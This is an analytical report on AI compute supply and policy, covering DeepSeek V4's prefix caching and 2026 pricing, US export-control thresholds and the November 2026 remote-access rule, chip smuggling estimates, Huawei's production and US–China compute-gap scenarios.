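An agent resends nearly the same text at every step, with a little added at the end. Prefix caching saves the keys and values for the unchanged part so the model doesn't have to process it again. DeepSeek stores them on solid-state drives, which are far cheaper than HBM.

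Loading a saved cache from a drive works well only if the cache is small. A drive that reads 7 GB per second can load V4-Pro's 5 GB cache in under a second, while eight B200s would need half a minute to process the prompt again. Loading a 250 GB cache from the same drive would take 36 seconds, which would save little or no time but would still free the chips for other work.

Every layer of V4 uses uncompressed entries for the last 128 tokens. Saving these entries for every position in the text would take about eight times as much space as all the compressed entries, and the system would read back only the last few. DeepSeek-AI can save them all, save them at regular intervals, or save none and recompute them. To recompute them, the model has to reread 7,808 tokens, which is less than 1% of a million-token prompt. This is 128 tokens for each of its 61 layers, since each layer's entries depend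 on the 128 tokens before them in the layer below.

DeepSeek passes much of the saving on to its customers. In early September, its *Models & Pricing* page listed V4-Pro's input at $1.32 per million tokens at peak hours, or $0.044 if the text was already in the cache. At those prices, the WFDB-x project, whose agents reread an average of 254,000 tokens in each of 18,655 calls, would have paid about $6,300 for its input without caching and $210 if all of it had come from the cache. V4.1-Flash needs an eighth of the previous generation's disk space, according to DeepSeek's announcement, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model's off-peak price for cached input is $0.003 per million tokens.

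### DeepSeek's prices in 2026

When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said the price of V4-Pro could fall once Huawei made more Ascend 950 chips in the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. The price then changed considerably, but not in the way this dependence on chip supply would suggest.

| From | V4-Pro output, peak ($ per million tokens) | Off-peak |
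|---|---|---|
| April (launch) | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| May (permanent discount) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 16 August | 3.96 | 1.98 |
| 14 September (V4.1-Flash answers instead) | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The 75% cut in May started a price war among Chinese developers, and by the end of June DeepSeek had announced surcharges for peak hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The peak hours, 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays, match the Chinese working day. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared the new system to electricity markets. DeepSeek raised its prices again in August, by more than fourfold for peak hours according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026).

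The peak surcharge is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips during the day. A company with spare capacity has little reason to push customers towards the night, and DeepSeek says the scheme is meant to "balance demand". The overall price rise is harder to interpret. A customer who used V4-Pro evenly through the week would have paid an average of $2.39 from August, 2.7 times the May price but still less than the launch price. The May price may have been too low to last, and the August version of the model was better at agent tasks, so DeepSeek could charge more for it.

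In September the price fell because DeepSeek changed the model. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters to process input and 16 billion to generate output, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion for each, and DeepSeek says this lets it serve more users at lower cost. DeepSeek also says V4.1-Flash outperformed V4-Pro in tests by several parties. Franzen found that the early outside evidence pointed to better value for money more than to a clear lead in ability. By mid-November DeepSeek had not released V4.1-Pro, so customers who wanted its largest model had been getting a smaller one for two months. DeepSeek may have done this to save chips, but it is equally possible that V4.1-Pro wasn't ready.

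American prices are much higher. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 in August, almost 13 times DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro. Customers pay more for a stronger model, and DeepSeek has to keep its prices low because anyone with enough hardware can offer its openly released models. The price difference therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had a worse chip shortage. Changes in one company's prices are better evidence of scarcity than differences between companies.

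OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra for very long requests, while DeepSeek charges the same rate per token at any length up to a million tokens but doubles it at busy times. V4's small cache probably explains part of the difference, since a long request takes up little extra memory. OpenAI may also charge more because customers with very long texts are willing to pay.

### Busy servers and delayed plans

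Companies can also ration capacity without raising prices. Before the switch to V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek capped simultaneous requests at 500 for V4-Pro and 2,500 for the smaller V4-Flash. When DeepSeek-AI tested V4 against its rivals in the spring, it left some results blank for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 because their servers were too busy to respond. It also left OpenAI's GPT-5.4 out of the million-token tests because a large share of those requests got no response. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no reason for OpenAI's failures, which may have been technical, but unreliable service at long context was evidently not limited to Chinese companies.

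By November the shortage was affecting plans for future models. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, and that China's leading chip maker, SMIC, was already running at 98% of capacity. New US rules had just made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, which was the source of about 30% of the computing power they used. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres.

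Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested early in their own data centres.

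## What US export rules restrict

Chinese companies rent chips abroad largely because US rules stop them from buying the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, requires a licence to export AI chips that exceed certain technical limits. It has revised the limits several times since 2022, and each revision changed the kind of chip Chinese developers could buy.

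### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, which gives almost the same result. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

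BIS released the first controls on October 7, 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". A chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions. These were roughly the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip when BIS drafted the rule. The H800 has more than three times the A100's TPP, but its slower links kept it outside the rule.

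The link test rested on the idea that a developer can't do much with fast chips if they exchange data slowly. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS put too much weight on links and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Chip makers could also understate the link speed, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could raise later. DeepSeek successfully trained V3 on H800s, which supports the criticism.

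In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted every data centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, regardless of its links. For weaker chips it added a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could split one powerful processor into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and sell them as a set. Splitting a processor this way lowers the TPP of each chip but not its performance density.

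| Chip | TPP | Two-way link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | no | no |

The 2023 rule also covers chips that meet either of two criteria: a TPP of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 was evidently designed to fall just short of both. Its TPP of 2,368 is too low for the first, and its density of 2.9 is too low for the second.

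### Limits on memory and the H20 reversals

Neither version measured memory, so the H20 could have more HBM than the H100.

BIS extended its controls to memory in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The rule restricts HBM that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which covered every type then in production. It also applies to HBM that South Korean companies make, because the US claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. In the same package, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List of foreign buyers that American suppliers need a licence to ship to.

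The HBM limit applies to memory sold separately, not to memory already packaged with a processor. It therefore restricted Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, who need to buy HBM for their own products, while Nvidia could keep selling H20s with 96 GB each.

That lasted until April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the same memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to issue them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities had begun to question the chip's security and discourage companies from buying it, and their opposition soon replaced US licensing as the main obstacle to H20 sales.

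### Permission to sell the H200

The H200, a much stronger chip, has followed a similar course. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers (*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on January 15 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had normally refused licences for such chips, but it now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

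The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The B200 meets neither, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. So the US allowed China a chip with 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, but kept China one generation behind.

Exporters must screen their customers, and they may ship to China at most half as much of a product, measured in TPP, as they have shipped to customers in the United States. The chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia, must also be tested in an American laboratory on the way. This makes them US imports, so the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

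*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. In August, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Even 10,000 H200s have about five times the arithmetic speed of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

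By then China was also issuing import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips per company, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already passed the American controls.

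Nvidia then stopped shipping to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to October 25 and had no plans to sell more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

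These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were the ones Nvidia sold that quarter, it would have charged $4,000 for each, a fraction of what an H200 costs. Either the stockpile is smaller than reported, or Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or has not recorded them yet. In any case, Chinese developers can use far fewer H200s in China than Washington approved, and much of the difference is due to Beijing's decisions.

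### Closing the rental route

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can open a subsidiary abroad, or rent chips in someone else's data centre. Exporting chips to such a subsidiary has required a licence since November 2023. In May 2026, BIS repeated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, even if the chips go to a third country. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), companies had been unsure how BIS was enforcing its chip rules, and a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had added to the confusion.

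Chinese developers could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer train on them.

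In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

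The replacement is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, 2026, before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the fullest account of the rule's terms. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

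BIS did not declare that renting is an export. It attached the condition to the chips, so the legal trigger is still a shipment or transfer of hardware. Several provisions extend the reach of that trigger:

- Data centres count as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator can't stay below the limit by dividing a linked system among several buildings.
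- The condition stays with the chips. If an operator buys them for local customers and later passes them on, or switches them to Chinese customers above the limit, it needs a licence then, even if it was not the original buyer.
- Export rules usually ignore small amounts of American content in a foreign product. This rule does not, so a supplier can't avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

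Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. Those without one by then may "face future export restrictions". The chips are already installed and the operators may be outside American jurisdiction, so the most effective threat is to refuse them the next generation of chips.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. ByteDance could presumably use it for TikTok's recommendation system, but the exception does not cover language models.

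A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says there is a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

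The third part concerns chip factories. After a TSMC-made part turned up in a Huawei AI chip in 2024, BIS told manufacturers to presume that any advanced processor they make is a restricted AI chip. They can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the chip has too few transistors. If the designer isn't on a list of approved companies, the new rule leaves manufacturers and packaging companies with fewer ways to do this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This part targets Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and have them made abroad, which is the main alternative to buying from Nvidia.

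### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Dividing the limit by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that Chinese customers can rent before the data centre's suppliers need a licence. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, but only 200 GB300s, because the GB300 is particularly fast with 4-bit numbers. It does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000.

| Cluster | TPP (millions) | Multiple of the limit |
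|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, one server | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 32 GB300s | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| 512 H100s | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| 512 GB300s, Nvidia's million-token test | 30.7 | 2.6 |
| 2,048 H800s, DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 H200s | 158 | 13 |
| 12,288 GB300s, Nvidia's largest test | 737 | 61 |

Nvidia's million-token test exceeds the limit because it ran on new chips. It would still exceed the limit, by a factor of 1.7, if only the chips' 8-bit speed counted. The same number of H100s would be allowed.

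The work on small models is far below the limit. Ghadia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 5-million-token sequences on eight H100s, about 1% of the limit. LMSYS used 32 GB300s, or 16% of the limit, for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A Chinese university or small company can rent the hardware for either project without anyone applying for a licence under this part of the rule.

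TPP measures speed, so the rule limits the size of a cluster, not how long a customer may use it. V3's pre-training took 54 days on a cluster 2.7 times the limit. On a rented cluster at the limit, with equally efficient chips, it would take about 146 days. V4-Pro would take about 14 months, too long to keep up with rivals. A customer could therefore train a model like V3, which was near the frontier at the end of 2024, without a licence, but training a current flagship requires either a licence or chips in China.

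The limit also does not account for memory, which matters a great deal for long context. An H200 counts the same as an H100 but has 76% more HBM. The limit allows 758 H200s, with about 107,000 GB in total, compared with 60,000 GB for 333 B200s and 56,000 GB for 200 GB300s. A customer who mainly needs memory for long texts would do best with the H200, the oldest of these three chips.

By the earlier calculation, a server with eight H200s can hold V4-Pro and serve up to 51 users at once, each with a million tokens of context. The limit allows 94 such servers, enough for about 4,800 of these users at the same time. That would be plenty for a specialised service but not for one of China's large chatbots.

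The new limit also conflicts with Beijing's restrictions on chip imports. If a Chinese company has to keep most of its 100,000 licensed H200s outside the mainland, as James reported, those chips would be more than 100 times the limit. The company would then need Washington's permission a second time to use them, unless its existing licences already cover such use.

### Objections and doubts about enforcement

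The rule is likely to constrain pre-training more than the later stages, because a developer could rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. This doesn't help much with pre-training, since a network good enough for a single run would probably make the sites "linked". But when serving a model, the developer can send each user's request to a different site. The separate attempts in reinforcement learning can also run at different sites, although the developer has to send updated parameters to every site.

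Law firms also seem to differ on whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Wiley describes it as applying to the computing power provided to "an entity" from China, which would allow two start-ups to rent 700 H100s each in the same building. Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests that their use is added together. The firm lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the main points industry should comment on.

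Suppliers need a licence only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and a Chinese developer could hide its involvement by using a company registered elsewhere. Export law counts awareness that the use is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking. The rule also obliges data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This works only as well as the checks are done, and a data centre operator with empty racks has little reason to be thorough. The exception for recommendation systems makes the checks harder, since the same chips can train a language model.

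The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the two halves of US policy conflict. It describes cloud access as the easiest option for companies that can't buy chips, but argues that selling H200s gives China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, under conditions that are hard to enforce. Nvidia and its allies in the administration have argued that without the sales, China would buy more from Huawei and depend less on American technology. Beijing has refused to let most of the chips in, which weakens this argument because China is reducing its dependence anyway.

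Companies also object to how the rule treats past arrangements with Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls its statements about whether these were legal "contestable". If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was right in 2009 and 2014 that renting is not an export, the operators did nothing wrong, and many invested on that assumption. How the rule was written has drawn criticism too. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before with a BIS rule.

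*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the measures interfere with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. Chinese analysts whom Tao interviewed expect a prolonged halt in H200 deliveries to speed up the move to domestic chips.

The first effects in Southeast Asia went beyond what the text of the rule required. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries altogether. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for such projects on hold. Suppliers and lenders who can't tell which customers are safe have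 stopped dealing with all of them, so doubts about enforcement may matter less than they seem to for now. If BIS grants licences quickly or narrows the rule after the comments, some of this business will come back.

One gap is that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. The new rule applies to chips that leave the country or change hands abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover those that stay.

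### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or the cloud, without needing a shipment to trigger its authority. The current rule would also stand on firmer legal ground. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers much as banks do.

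The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, but the Senate still has to pass it and the president has to sign it. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will probably have to start again. Michael McCaul, a Republican House member, expects chip export legislation to win support from both parties in the next Congress, Tao reports.

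The administration may act sooner. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said in late November that it would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also said that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures. Nanos and colleagues also expect further legislation, including a bill called MATCH, which targets the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips.

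## How much computing power each side has

Nobody publishes a total for the AI chips that Chinese companies can use. The chips are supplied by importers, smugglers, Chinese chip makers and foreign cloud companies, several of which have good reasons not to disclose how much they supply. So researchers estimate each channel separately and convert the results to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same rated arithmetic speed. Chinese companies could use an estimated 2.8 million H100e in early 2026, and American cloud companies owned roughly six times as much.

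### Where China's chips come from

The most detailed count is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Channel | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | sales data and company filings |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | company reports and shipment figures |
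| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | simulation based on reported cases |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | simulation based on known data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | sum |

Each simulation run draws a value for every uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the total. Repeating this many thousands of times turns guesses about the inputs into a range for the total, but doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

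Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's supply because the sellers are public companies. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because they do arithmetic much more slowly than H100s. But an H20 has 1.2 times the HBM capacity and memory bandwidth of an H100, so the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s on either measure. Counting in H100e therefore seriously understates China's capacity to serve long contexts.

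The count leaves out the H200s that arrived later in 2026. If all ten approved buyers received about 10,000 each, those chips would add 100,000 H100e to the count. The 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would more than double all of China's legal imports if Beijing let them in.

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-designed chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu supply most of the rest. ChinaTalk is more confident about the number of chips than about their performance, because few outsiders have tested whether the chips reach their rated speeds.

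Many of these chips are Chinese only in design. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made over 2 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so all the Huawei chips in the count would need about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have supplied the dies for nearly all of these chips, which would amount to about 700,000 H100e. The real figure is probably lower because some dies fail during assembly and Huawei also used dies from SMIC. These chips are already counted in the Chinese-designed row, so they don't add to the total. TSMC has since stopped supplying the customer involved.

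Rented capacity is the largest item and the least certain, since cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk started from known projects, mainly a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is based on the American cloud capacity that American laboratories don't rent.

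Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs, because the chips exchange data with each other inside the data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that the companies can do this, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be more of an obstacle, as one reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out.

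The low end of the overall range is the sum of the four channels' low ends, and the high end is the sum of their high ends. All four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so the range is probably too wide. Two checks support the middle of the range. A second ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, estimated how much computing power China would need to train and serve its models, and arrived at nearly the same total. The same reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. (A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP.) If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the count's 1.8 million H100e inside China.

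### Smuggling and the estimate of 1.5 GW

Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI relied mainly on indictments and press reports, and counted only chips that physically entered China.

A single court case can change such estimates substantially. US prosecutors accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. In response, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

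Nanos and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in December 2026, say that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Including its share of the server's power, an H100 draws about 1.3 kW and a B200 about 1.8 kW, so 1.5 GW would run 1.2 million H100s or 830,000 B200s. That is 1.2 to 1.9 million H100e, two to three times Epoch AI's median, though the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of a year more than Epoch AI's.

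In public trade statistics, China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

Some of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may export. But the machines that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Their average price rose steeply in 2026 and exceeded that of servers shipped to the United States. Nanos and colleagues conclude that many of the machines sent to China contained AI chips, and put the visible trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026.

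The price argument is persuasive, but it accounts for only part of the 1.5 GW estimate. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys 220,000 chips, which draw about 0.4 GW. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Adding that difference brings the total to about 0.5 GW, a third of the estimate. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private data and its belief that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. The 2026 figures may also include licensed H200s, since customs categories don't separate legal chips from illegal ones.

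Nvidia played down smuggling for years. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. The company has also argued that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre because Nvidia won't support or repair them, but that doesn't establish how many chips have been smuggled.

It can be hard to tell renting from smuggling, as the case of Megaspeed shows. US officials were investigating the Singapore company over supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note from December 2026, cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In November, leaks about Huang's personal ties to a Megaspeed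 executive turned the case into a scandal. Huang resigned at the board's request but returned within weeks, and on November 23 the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the list. The table counts chips as rented if such a company rents them out from its own data centres, and as smuggled if it sends them on to China. Outsiders usually can't tell what the company did with its chips, so they may count some twice.

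### The American stock

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. About 72% of the computing power ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, so the United States hosts about seven times as much.

American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million, mostly in chips it designed itself. That is almost twice as much as all of China can use, including rented chips. Some American-owned chips count towards both countries' totals because Chinese customers rent them.

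These totals go out of date fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the whole world had bought before then. The two figures are not quite comparable because they convert chips to H100e differently. The older total uses 8-bit speed, which makes a GB300 equal to 2.5 H100s. The forecast uses TPP, which counts the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic and makes it equal to 3.8. Developers use 4-bit numbers more for serving than for training, so the 8-bit conversion is the better guide to training.

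### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Huawei makes far more chips than observers expected a few years ago. In an earlier analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations assumed for the sake of argument that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and called that double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which matches the company's plans as reported by the Wall Street Journal. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, and at most 6% within the margin of error. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is about seven times as powerful on paper. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2%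 as much computing power as the United States.

Memory limits Huawei more than the supply of processors does. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all of its advanced capacity. HBM is much scarcer, and Huawei has built its 2026 range around what it can get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
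| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and two young Chinese suppliers, CXMT and XMC. With Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach 11% of Nvidia's output.

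More memory will only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Huawei's chips are also falling further behind. Epoch AI divides the gap into two factors, counting only what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic speed from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 the first factor falls to 11 but the second rises to 9, so the gap is still about 100 times. SMIC can't buy the machines it would need to print transistors as densely as TSMC, which fits about twice as many in the same area. Huawei plans to fit more by stacking layers of transistors, but its first Ascend chip with this technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

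Huawei's outlook is somewhat better for long contexts. Measured by memory bandwidth, its output of chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. A given number of Ascend chips is therefore more useful for serving agents than for training.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It calculates how this gap would change under two American policies.

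In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 times, or to 3 times if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop the smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. This raises the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12. After that, the gap depends on Chinese production. It reaches 17 times in 2030 if production grows slowly but falls to 5 times if it grows fast.

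A range from 3 to 17 sounds as if almost anything could happen. It is easier to interpret as the share of the American total that Chinese firms would have in 2030:

| American policy | Slow growth of Chinese chip production | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Renting through American clouds | 20% (gap of 5 times) | 33% (3 times) |
| Strict enforcement | 6% (17 times) | 20% (5 times) |

Fast growth in chip production and access to foreign chips each add 13 or 14 percentage points to China's share, regardless of the other. So Washington's decisions and the success of China's factories matter about equally in Rhodium's numbers. The gap of 17 times looks extreme mainly because China's share in that case is so small that a few points change the ratio a lot.

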